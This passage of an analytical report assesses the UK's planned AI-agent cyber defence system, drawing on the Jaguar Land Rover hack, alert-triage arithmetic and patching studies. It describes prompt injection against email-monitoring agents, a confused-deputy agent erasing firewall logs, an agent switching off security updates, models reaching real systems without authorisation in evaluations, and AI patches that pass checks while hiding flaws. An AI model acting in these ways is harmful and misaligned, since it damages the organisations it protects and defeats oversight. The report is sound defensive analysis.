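The largest part is easy to reconstruct. The stoppage cut British output by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, and the Centre put JLR's lost profit and fixed costs at £108 million a week, or £540 million over five weeks. The Centre then assumed that output would rise in a straight line from 8 October to early January. JLR would then lose an average of half its normal output for about 13 weeks, equivalent to another six and a half weeks of complete stoppage, or £700 million.

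But JLR was back to normal by mid-November. Assuming the same straight-line recovery, the £700 million falls to about £290 million, and suppliers would have lost less too. So the true cost may be closer to £1.5 billion after all, though not because of the loan. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, expected the Centre to check its first estimates in 2026, but press reports that October still used the original range.

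The estimate also leaves out JLR's overseas plants and any ransom, which makes it too low. The Centre doesn't seem to exaggerate habitually. It had estimated that the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op would cost £270 million to £440 million, but the BBC reported that the two companies put the total at £506 million.

JLR itself booked much smaller cyber costs, £196 million for July to September 2025 and £64 million for the following quarter, according to The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover losses deepen after crippling cyber attack*. The first sum apparently included consultants but not lost sales. Annual profit before tax and one-off items fell by far more, from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but JLR also blamed American tariffs, the Chinese market and the retirement of old Jaguar models.

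### Four chances to limit the damage

Nobody has published enough about the attack or the May blueprint to test the claim properly, so any answer is an inference. If the New York Times account is broadly right, a better defence could have made a difference during the break-in, the spread through the network, the shutdown or the recovery.

The hackers broke in through weaknesses in old software and hardware. If one of these was a known flaw on a machine connected to the internet, a scanner outside the network could have spotted it and warned JLR, much as the NCSC's existing services do. JLR would still have had to fix the flaw, which is hard when factories depend on the machine. A system that could act as well as warn might have blocked access to the machine within minutes, but only if JLR had allowed an agent to interfere with production equipment. The usual solution is to replace such a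 machine or restrict access to it with a firewall, which can help even if nobody has discovered the flaw yet.

JLR's response to the June leak suggests that a general warning was not enough to prevent the hack. The company took the warning seriously and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but patching a server doesn't remove an intruder who has already moved to other systems.

The best chance to prevent the attack came in the two months after the leak. The hackers probably needed powerful accounts and access to much of the network to threaten both the main servers and the backups. An agent could have searched the logs for signs of this, such as an administrator's account connecting to backup servers it had never used. It could have checked thousands of machines this way every day, which few security teams have the staff to do.

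Speed hardly mattered at this stage, because an analyst could have spent a week investigating an alert in July and still finished in time. A system that only flags threats could therefore have been enough, as long as somebody followed up the alert and found all of the intruders' ways in. A system that acts on threats itself might even have made things worse. If it had locked one stolen account and missed others, the hackers would have known that JLR had noticed them and might have launched the ransomware early. Network segmentation and separate administrator passwords would have made it harder for them to spread, even if nobody had noticed them.

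This is also where a national system might have added the most. Microsoft was already tracking the group, according to Goldman and colleagues, but told JLR who the intruders were only in the days after the breach. If Microsoft or GCHQ knew in July which servers the group was using, an agent could have searched JLR's records for connections to them. Microsoft declined to comment, and what GCHQ knew at the time is not public.

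Once the ransomware was running, serious losses were much harder to avoid. JLR's decision to shut down its own systems stopped the factories, but it was probably right, because it reportedly kept the attackers from taking complete control. A defence system that could act might have isolated the first infected machines in seconds. But JLR still wouldn't have known which other machines the hackers controlled, and might have shut everything down anyway.

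A flagging system could have helped at this stage by showing which parts of the network were clean. If JLR had been confident that the hackers had not reached the factories, it might have kept some lines running. The Cyber Monitoring Centre thought the shutdown indicated at least a significant risk that the hackers had reached factory equipment or would reach it, but it could not tell whether they had. Strictly separating the office and factory networks would have reduced that risk, although a car plant also needs office systems to order parts and ship vehicles.

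Recovery was slow partly because JLR could no longer trust its user accounts. Shrestha called more than 30,000 staff on site to reset their passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. He also had to check whether the hackers had got into Microsoft 365, which the company needed for communication. His team deliberately worked slowly to make sure the attackers couldn't strike again.

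Alerts could have helped the team decide which accounts and machines to trust. A system that could act on its own could have rebuilt computers and replaced credentials faster, but people would still have had to confirm the identities of 30,000 employees. Backups beyond the ransomware's reach and a well-rehearsed restart plan might have saved more time than either. In RUSI's *Hackers targeted JLR months before cyber attack that halted production* (2025), cyber security researcher Jamie MacColl similarly said that any organisation of JLR's size would have vulnerabilities, and that the question was how resilient it would be once somebody got in. Based on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figures, restarting a week earlier would have saved JLR alone about £108 million.

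Each kind of defence would have needed information or access from inside the company:

| Stage | To flag a problem | To act on it | For ordinary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | List of equipment and software versions | Control of firewalls; knowledge of which machines production depends on | The same list, with patching and replacement records |
| Spread | Logins, programs running on each machine, connections between machines | Rights to lock accounts and isolate machines | Record of which accounts and machines need to connect |
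| Shutdown | Live alerts from offices and factories | Control of network connections; map of how factory and office systems depend on each other | The same map, and a tested shutdown plan |
| Recovery | Login and file history from before the break-in | Control of backups and staff accounts | Offline backups and reliable staff records |

An internet scanner could collect some of the equipment data but almost none of the rest. The claim that the system would have made the hack "dramatically less likely" is therefore defensible if JLR had connected it to its internal logs by early summer and staff had investigated its alerts thoroughly. The claim is much harder to defend for a system that only scans from outside or sends general warnings, because JLR had a warning in June and the attack still succeeded.

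### Whether a carmaker would qualify

JLR might not have had access to the system. A carmaker doesn't usually count as critical national infrastructure, so JLR would qualify only if the system covers the "other major companies" LBC listed. In April Jarvis told businesses that no government could "substitute for the decisions" they had to make themselves.

The attack is a good argument for a wider definition. It affected more than 5,000 organisations, though the hackers broke into only one, and ministers thought JLR important enough to override the usual lending criteria. But if a company qualifies because thousands of others depend on it, many other manufacturers and retailers would qualify too, and the system would become much larger than one for power stations and water companies.

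Membership would also change the state's role. RUSI's *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth* (2025) points out that the state would presumably have taken charge if armed men had held the Solihull plant to ransom. But in cyber attacks, officials tend to attend only as observers. With agents on JLR's network, the government would have been involved months before any emergency.

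### Why Marks & Spencer needed different help

The attack on Marks & Spencer in April 2025 also caused weeks of disruption, but it started differently. The intruders in the retail attacks used phishing to get in and demanded ransoms, according to Goldman and colleagues. An agent that watched logins might have caught them once they were in, but a strict identity check before any password reset would have been simpler.

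Shared warnings look more useful in that case. Marks & Spencer was having trouble with card payments by 22 April, the Co-op shut down some of its systems on 30 April, and Harrods confirmed an attack on 1 May, according to Computer Weekly's timeline. If Marks & Spencer had worked out the details of its attack by 22 April, a national system would have had about a week to pass them on before the Co-op shutdown.

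The same warning probably wouldn't have protected JLR. Even if the company had trained every member of its help desk to recognise a fake caller, an attack that exploited a flaw in an old server could still have stopped production at its factories. A system that is good at preventing one of these attacks won't necessarily prevent the other.

### The missing evidence

JLR and the National Crime Agency have declined to discuss the details of the hack while the investigation is open. To settle whether the system would have stopped it, they would need to publish the date and route of the first break-in, whether a patch was available, and whether the hackers reached factory equipment. GCHQ would also need to disclose which companies the system would cover, what data it would collect from them, and what its agents could do without approval.

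The most useful evidence would be a list of the alerts that JLR's existing security tools raised between June and August 2025. If the tools raised alerts that nobody followed up, a new system that only flags threats would probably have added to the backlog. If they recorded the intruders' activity but raised no alert, AI agents might have spotted the intruders in time, and researchers could test this by running an agent on the old logs. But if the old machines kept no useful records, an agent would have had nothing to examine.

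## Which defensive tasks AI agents can be trusted with

An AI agent could have searched Jaguar Land Rover's login records for intruders without endangering its factories. Locking accounts or cutting off servers would have been riskier, because production depended on them. Some specialists therefore support using agents in defence but want tight limits on what they can change on live systems. These specialists trust AI more than Hutchins does, but would give it less freedom than Jarvis seemed to promise in April.

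Dave Chismon of the NCSC made the fullest case for this in September 2026, in *One does not simply defend agentically*. He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker mostly needs to know whether an exploit works, while a defender who wants to install a patch or close a port also has to satisfy everyone who depends on the machine.

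### Rating an action by the harm it could do

Like Hutchins, Chismon points out that attackers get clear feedback and defenders often don't. But he puts more weight on the fact that defenders act on the systems they are meant to protect, so their mistakes can do damage there, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives two of Chismon's examples: a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to connect remotely, and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon wrote that a botched defence which stops the company's IT would look to some board members much like an attack, except that they can't complain to an attacker.

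He concluded that a person still has to weigh each action and be accountable for it, and that organisations should automate the least risky actions first. The NCSC's framework for identifying those actions has five factors. The ratings below are only illustrative and cover two actions an agent might take at the water company from earlier examples.

| Factor | Locking one office worker's account | Patching every pump controller |
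|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person | Every pumping station |
| Impact if it goes wrong | Somebody can't work for a while | Pumps may stop |
| Criticality of the system | Usually low | Very high |
| Predictability | High, since IT staff do it every day | Low, unless engineers have tested the patch on that model |
| Reversibility | A few seconds to unlock | Possibly a visit to each site |

AI tends to pose the least risk when it only advises a person, such as by summarising threat intelligence for analysts, because a bad summary can mislead an analyst but can't directly take a server offline.

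For anything beyond advice, Chismon wants research into how to prove that a seemingly safe action is safe. Suppose an agent proposes closing a port on the water company's billing server because nothing has connected to it for three months. A program might still use the port once a year to send figures to the regulator, and three months of logs could miss it. One research question ITPro reported is whether AI could examine a program and identify every network connection it could ever make. If so, the agent could show that closing the port was safe. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on.

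Rik Ferguson of Forescout, who supports Cyber Shield, has similar worries about industrial and medical equipment. He thinks AI can help most with tasks like mapping what is on a network, connecting related alerts and intervening early. But he told Professional Security that in critical environments "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". For example, a hospital scanner that sends odd traffic may be infected, but someone should check whether a patient is in it before software disconnects it.

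A weakness of this position is that all five factors describe the danger of acting, although waiting can be more dangerous. If ransomware is spreading through an office, doing nothing looks better on every line of the table than disconnecting a laptop, but it is still the wrong decision. The framework is useful for comparing actions, but an organisation also has to estimate what an intruder could do while it waits for approval.

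### Finding vulnerabilities

Searching for vulnerabilities is one of the safest jobs for an agent, because it can work on a copy of the software. If it reports a flaw that isn't there, somebody wastes time checking, but the software in use isn't affected.

The best-documented test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The figure was 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

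Older methods that don't use language models can also find many of the flaws in the contest software. *SoK* (2026), a detailed study of the contest, tested ordinary fuzzing on the same software. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers credit largely to language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system had been given information about which code had recently changed, which narrowed the search.

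The contest also showed how difficult it is to keep such systems running, which a national service would have to do for years. Three of the seven had severe stability problems within the six days of the contest. Two of them stopped, probably because one piece of software needed about a terabyte of disk space to process. Another ran out of memory after producing little except 1,200 demonstrations of the same flaw.

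There is little doubt that AI can find software vulnerabilities. By March 2026 the contest teams had gone on to find 83 in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their contest systems relied on models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Mythos and its successors are much better at finding flaws. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that two government pilots in Britain helped to find and patch over 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. It does not report how serious those were or how many an ordinary scanner would have found.

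The risk grows when an agent searches live networks instead of copies. The NCSC envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses by attacking, and "blue" agents that defend. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A red agent could stray in the same way and break into another company while looking for weaknesses in the one it was testing.

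The NCSC issued interim advice in August after these incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations to run higher-risk agents in a sealed-off environment, block network connections by default where possible, and be able to halt an agent immediately. It also warned them not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. This advice is easier to follow for an agent that reads source code than for one that probes a working network.

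### Writing patches

The DARPA contestants patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, which is 68% of the total and 80% of those they found. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. That is far quicker than British public bodies usually manage, but it doesn't include the time needed to install the patch.

It is also hard to tell whether a patch is right, because a wrong patch can pass all the usual automatic checks. These test whether the program still builds, no longer crashes on the input that triggered the flaw, and passes its existing tests.

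*SoK* measured how often this happens by giving the planted flaws to two general-purpose patching agents and having two experts review the results. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but the experts rejected 20 of those patches (38%). They rejected 26 of 57 (46%) from the other, simpler agent.

Some of the bad patches hid the symptom. If a malformed file sent the program into an endless loop, for instance, the agent might cap the number of repetitions without fixing the loop. Others blocked one route to the flaw but missed another. One patch stopped a video program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of the picture, and another introduced a memory leak.

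The better contest systems did more checking and had lower error rates. About 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong. A third team, Shellphish, had no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly and submitted fewer.

*SoK* tested 2025 models, and newer ones presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but recent research suggests that checking is still a problem. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) looked at flaws in software with a built-in language model, such as a chatbot that displays whatever the model writes. On average, 72.3% of the AI-generated patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. These flaws may be unusually hard to fix, because an agent has to anticipate everything the built-in model might produce.

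A bad patch can be worse than no patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch which stops the test attack but breaks part of a feature gives false assurance and hides the original flaw. If a water company installed such a patch, its staff would consider the server fixed while an attacker could still get in.

Vendors' figures rarely show whether repaired software still does everything it did before. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security said her company had combined its testing tool with a coding agent and cut an organisation's critical vulnerabilities from ten to zero in four runs. Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* includes her statement but no information on whether the organisation's software still worked fully after the repairs.

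Agents can already save a lot of work by drafting patches, as long as somebody who knows the software reviews them. People write bad patches too, and *SoK* did not measure how often, so it can't show that human programmers would have done better. But a national system might install the same patch on thousands of machines, so one mistake would do much more damage.

### Sorting alerts and the false-alarm problem

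Sorting alerts is the job most security companies want to give to AI. It changes nothing on the network, but it is harder than it sounds because attacks are rare.

Suppose a large organisation's network records 10 million events a day, such as logins, file transfers and programs starting up, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand will be real.

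For half of the alerts to be true, false alerts would also have to fall to about 10 a day. The detector could then wrongly flag only about one harmless event in a million, a thousandth of the original detector's rate. Catching 100% of the malicious events instead of 99% would barely change the share of alerts that are true.

Further checks can help a great deal. Suppose each check dismisses 99% of the false alerts it receives but mistakenly dismisses 5% of the true ones, and an analyst needs five minutes for each remaining alert.

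| Stage | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 834 hours |
| After one further check | 9.4 | 100 | 9 hours |
| After two further checks | 8.9 | 1 | 50 minutes |

The alerts in the first line would need more than a hundred analysts working eight-hour shifts, while one analyst could handle those in the last line in a morning. Losing one of the ten true alerts is often acceptable because an intruder usually does several suspicious things. If one intruder caused all ten events and the system had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all ten about once in a thousand times.

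The table assumes that the checks are independent, but a second AI model that reads the same log entry will probably make the same mistake as the first. For example, an engineer logging in from a hotel in Spain looks suspicious to both. A check helps most if it brings in new information, such as the engineer's holiday dates or their reply to a text message. AI agents could be good at this, because they can look things up in several places and decide what to look for next.

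*CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that divides the work among several agents. One decides what kind of investigation an alert needs, others collect evidence from logs and threat reports, and another weighs the evidence and reaches a decision. The paper reports that this produced substantially fewer false alarms than a single agent. It also cites research that put the share of false alerts in real security operations centres at close to 99%, although industry reports put it at 40–45%. A gap that large suggests that people count alerts, or define false ones, differently.

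Much of the other evidence is thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an AI agent sorted alerts without error, while rule-based software caught only 75% of the genuine threats. But the test used six invented alerts, four of which represented genuine threats, so the difference came from one alert. The agent also cut the average handling time from 7.5 minutes to 6, but that figure was simulated.

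*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, published in October 2026, describes a more realistic test. Each agent starts with one alert, searches a working log system for evidence and decides whether to pass the alert on, as a junior analyst would. The data comes from recorded attacks, and the researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. They described the use of such agents for first-line sorting as "largely underexplored", so companies are selling these products with little published research behind them.

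An agent can do much more harm by dismissing a true alert than by passing on a false one. A false alert takes up five minutes of an analyst's time, but if a true one is dismissed, an intruder may stay for two months, as one did at Jaguar Land Rover. A sensible first step would be to let agents collect the evidence and rank the alerts, while analysts regularly check a sample of those the agents would dismiss.

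### Containing an intruder

False alarms matter much more once a system acts on its own alerts. If the detector in the example locked an account every time it flagged something, it would lock out innocent people about 10,000 times a day. Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would do so about 10 times a day. An organisation might accept that if the people locked out were office workers who could get back in within five minutes, but probably not if one of them was the engineer on call during a flood.

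The same arithmetic supports Hutchins's idea of automatically disconnecting machines after the few kinds of alert that are almost never false. A vaguer alert, such as an unusual login, needs more investigation before anyone acts on it.

Asking a person to approve every action is safer but slow. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who observed that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". The article is about automated attacks, some of which go from gaining access to stealing data in minutes. Roth suggests removing every service, plug-in and login an organisation doesn't need, so that attackers have less to reach.

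Another answer is to decide beforehand. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that organisations should approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with a clear owner for each machine and a tested way to undo the change. The water company could agree that an agent may lock any office account for 30 minutes or disconnect any office laptop, but must call an engineer before it touches anything connected to a pump. The agent could then act within seconds in the office, where most intrusions start, under rules the company had set.

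This seems the best compromise between speed and safety. It also suits the breakout times better than case-by-case approval. But it works only if the company knows what each machine does. If somebody connected a pump controller to the office network years ago and never recorded it, the agent will treat it as an office computer.

There seems to be very little public evidence on how well AI agents contain intruders on working company networks. Simulations can show whether an agent isolates the right machines, but they usually leave out work, such as payroll or deliveries, that the agent would interrupt in a real company. The AI Security Institute's published tests don't help much because they measure AI's ability to attack. A fair trial would need to count both the intruders an agent stopped and the harmless work it disrupted.

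### Changing systems that people depend on

Automatic changes to live systems can cause widespread disruption even when no attacker is involved and no AI agent makes the decision. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, the source of the breakout times, sent customers a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and many GP surgeries in England couldn't open patient records.

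The update was a small file that listed new suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. It contained rules for 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have touched. The software ran in the core of Windows, so the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but a bug in that program let the file through.

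CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Staff had to go from one computer to the next, start each in a special mode and delete the file. The change was hard to reverse, even though it was only one small file, because it had disabled the connection through which CrowdStrike would have reversed it.

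An AI agent with permission to change machines across the country could cause the same kind of failure. Haigh wants Cyber Shield to be able to apply a defensive measure nationally and fast, and CrowdStrike's update was a defensive measure released widely and fast. Engineers usually guard against this by releasing a change in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases afterwards. But during an attack, waiting an hour leaves the other 99% of machines exposed, so the right delay depends on how bad the attack is and how well engineers understand the change.

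Infrastructure companies have further reasons to be careful. Many run highly customised equipment and struggle to test patches on it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The AI systems from the DARPA contest can check their own patches, which could help. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations by the spring of 2026. Among those that hadn't signed, some didn't understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission.

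Work on medical devices has gone better. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, works with the US health department to look for flaws in them and says it has fixed many. It had to build a new system because the devices often come without readable source code, and machine code is much harder for AI to analyse. People at hospitals and manufacturers work closely with the researchers, so the project involves much more human participation than an agent patching equipment by itself while patients are using it.

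### Agents that attackers can deceive

A defensive agent also gives attackers a new target. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance with the NCSC and their counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries, includes the example of an agent that monitors email for threats. An attacker hides instructions in a phishing message, and the agent follows them and downloads malware. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as the same kind of text.

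Security agents are especially exposed to this because their job is to read what attackers write. Emails, file names, web requests and even log entries can contain text that an intruder chose. An ordinary filter that compares a web address with a list can make mistakes, but an attacker can't change what it does by writing instructions to it.

The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent that installs patches wide access to its machines. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of what happened, although the employee has no right to delete the logs. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its powers for them.

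An agent can also make a system less safe by following its instructions, with no attacker involved. The agencies describe one that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs for its task, with credentials that expire soon afterwards. Agents should not be able to alter the logs that record their actions. It also makes sense to separate an agent that reads suspicious material from one that can make changes, so that a trick in an email reaches only the first. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that chose when to ask permission could be persuaded not to ask.

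These measures limit the harm a deceived agent can do, but they don't stop attackers from deceiving it. They also make the agent slower and less capable, even though the most useful agents for containment are those that can lock many accounts. If such an agent locks any account that behaves suspiciously, an attacker could get it to lock out the defenders without taking control of it, by making the accounts of the whole night shift look suspicious.

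Connecting agents nationally adds to the danger. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can spread false information to others that rely on it. A forged warning could make agents at all forty companies in the earlier example block something the companies need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents should agree before any of them takes a moderately risky action, and that a person should also approve the riskiest actions. As with false alarms, agreement between agents gives little protection if they all rely on the same forged warning.

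For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them unrestricted access to critical systems. The NCSC co-wrote that advice in the same month that GCHQ, its parent agency, announced a plan to build agents into the country's cyber defences. The advice and the plan are compatible if GCHQ's agents start with jobs such as finding flaws and sorting alerts, and gain the power to change live systems only after passing realistic tests, each of which would take up part of the five years.

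## Whether the system can be running within five years

A limited system could probably be running by May 2031, five years after Keast-Butler's lecture. Its AI agents would look for flaws, pass on warnings and lock accounts at organisations that have agreed to it. Agents are unlikely to be repairing systems at power stations and water companies across the country without asking anyone. By early December 2026 the government had run some pilots and budgeted for a first phase, but had not published the design, a delivery date or rules on who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

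### What the July plan requires

The NCSC's Cyber Shield plan of 7 July is the best available checklist, though GCHQ has not said how closely it follows the May blueprint. The plan lists six functions, which Computer Weekly described in detail.

| Function | What exists in some form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents that can explain themselves and safely make significant changes | Agents that advise people and draft patches | Proof that a change is safe before the agent makes it |
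| Agents that cooperate securely, for the country or for individual owners | Little that is public | A way for agents to verify and trust one another |
| Automatic discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities | Discovery, in pilots | Fixing without a person |
| Sharing insight between organisations to detect and contain threats | Warnings that people read and act on | Agents that act on each other's warnings |
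| Scanning critical British internet addresses and analysing the results | The NCSC's existing scanning | A full national picture |
| Rapid mitigation across the country | Blocking of malicious domains | Most other measures |

The Record identified the two extremes: automated scanning, which already exists, and fully autonomous fixing, which does not. The other entries are inferences from the NCSC's existing services and published tests of AI agents. The NCSC did not say which functions need "significant progress in research", but the first three are the most likely.

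The plan had no timeline, only a promise to "test, iterate, scale". It also left open who would be in charge of the agents. They could work under the authority of the organisation that owns the network, or "run national-level operations on behalf of the UK". The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* led with the second possibility, which is much harder to arrange because hundreds of companies would have to accept instructions from somebody else. A water company can switch on an agent on its own network without their agreement.

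### A five-year programme and a few pilots

In November the NCSC's annual review described Cyber Shield as a "five-year programme", according to techUK. This is the nearest thing to official support for the target the press reported in May. But a five-year programme doesn't have to produce a working national system in its fifth year, and techUK's summary gives no start date. If the programme began in July 2026, it would end in the summer of 2031, slightly after the May target.

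The review also seems to settle an earlier uncertainty about what the system is meant to do. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", which goes further than the "detect and flag" of the May briefing.

The most concrete progress is in finding flaws. Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code, found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC in October that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The two counts may include some of the same flaws. The NCSC is also piloting a National Cyber Coordination Function with partners, which could eventually decide when to apply a measure nationwide.

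The NCSC announced the programme with the science department, DSIT, which has since merged with the business department, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The NCSC's partner is now the culture department, DCMS. Such reorganisations usually delay a programme by some months while new officials learn the subject and budgets move.

Industry's role is still vague. The NCSC asked for partners in July, but four months later techUK was still asking how its members could take part. In October the Treasury named OpenAI and Anthropic as backers of a new biosecurity laboratory, with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but named no company for Cyber Shield.

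### £60 million for the first phase

The main new commitment came in the October Budget, which put £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was for the first phase, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Stan noted that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight.

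Of the £60 million, £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and security companies, which leaves £35 million for the core platform, the trials and everything else in the first phase. By the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate, Jaguar Land Rover lost £35 million in little more than two days of its shutdown.

A further £70 million will set up a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre at the NCSC to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. It isn't formally part of Cyber Shield, but it would do much of the scanning and analysis on the July list. Together the two projects have £130 million.

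The £90 million that Jarvis announced in April for wider resilience should not be added to this, because the government has since assigned it to another purpose. In December, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* presented it as support for small and medium-sized businesses, alongside a planned ban on ransom payments by public bodies and infrastructure operators.

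£130 million is probably enough for a good prototype and a few trials. It is much too little for a system that protects most of the country's infrastructure, unless the operators pay for most of it. If a thousand organisations joined and each needed two extra people to connect and supervise its agents, at £80,000 a year each, the staff alone would cost £160 million a year. That is more than the government has budgeted for both projects. Michael Adjei of Illumio told Computer Weekly that public bodies and infrastructure companies might struggle to sustain the investment.

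The NCSC hopes to move to "commercially scalable solutions", so it evidently expects security companies to sell much of the system. A bank can afford to buy from them more easily than a local council can. Neither the plan nor the Budget explained who would pay for organisations that can't afford it.

### Permission to work on private networks

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access or impair a computer without authorisation. An agent is authorised if the computer's owner installs it and decides what it may do. This is probably one reason the NCSC wants agents to work under the control of the computers' owners, and it means a first version could run without a new law.

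A company's consent may not cover every system it uses, though. A water company may lease a pump controller from a manufacturer that stops supporting it if anyone else changes the software, and its billing may run on a cloud provider's machines. An agent that works across both systems needs contracts with the manufacturer and the cloud provider as well, and either can refuse.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly regulates the operators of essential services. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would require faster and fuller incident reporting, strengthen regulators and cover more IT suppliers. As introduced in November 2025, it would also let a minister order a regulated organisation to take specific steps, such as monitoring a system more closely or isolating it, against a threat to national security.

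Such an order could help in an emergency, but it is a poor legal basis for agents that act in seconds, because the minister has to identify the threat and decide what is proportionate before the operator can carry out the order. The power also wouldn't reach most companies. Lord Birt complained that the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Jaguar Land Rover, as a carmaker, would probably still be outside it, and most of the public sector is too.

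MPs debated the Bill on 24 November, after the Lords had added a clause on AI agents. By then it had been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*), longer than GCHQ reportedly allowed for the whole defence system. Even after the Bill becomes law, ministers and regulators will have to settle security requirements, reporting deadlines and the definition of a critical supplier through secondary legislation and guidance.

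The National Cyber Action Plan could fill some of the gaps, but it is about a year late. The government first planned to publish it by the end of 2025, and postponed it again in July when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that officials were now aiming for 9 December. The measures the government has announced in advance deal with ransomware and don't cover what defensive agents may do.

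### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an agent at one electricity company wrongly concludes that a maintenance program is malicious and warns the national platform. The platform passes the warning on, and a water company's agent responds by disconnecting a pump controller that uses the same program, which cuts off the water supply to several villages.

The water company owned the agent and gave it permission, so it seems responsible for what the agent did. But a security company built the agent, the NCSC ran the platform and the electricity company supplied the mistaken warning. If the warning had come from secret intelligence, the water company could not have checked it. A cautious company lawyer would want all of this settled before the agent was allowed to control a pump.

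Parliament has discussed related questions without settling this one. The Lords debated personal liability for executives whose companies neglect their security. The new AI clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Jack Miller of the security company HelmGuard wrote for LBC that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also objected that companies would not have to report near misses.

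The clause should help investigators learn from accidents. So should the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which the Budget created to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are also studying how to respond to incidents with autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). These measures do not settle who would pay in the water company's case.

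The government's best opportunity to work out which actions an agent may take and who covers the damage is probably a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out a new technology under a regulator's supervision. A few operators could agree on both in advance. The Treasury wants a sandbox for defensive agents in infrastructure, the public sector and industry, but so far the government has only promised to decide what it would look like.

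### Sharing data with competitors and the state

Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought the "biggest challenge" would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private industry to share intelligence in a way that is trusted and useful. Companies have good reasons to withhold it. An airline's security records, for example, might reveal to a rival which booking system keeps failing, or to a regulator that the airline ignored a warning.

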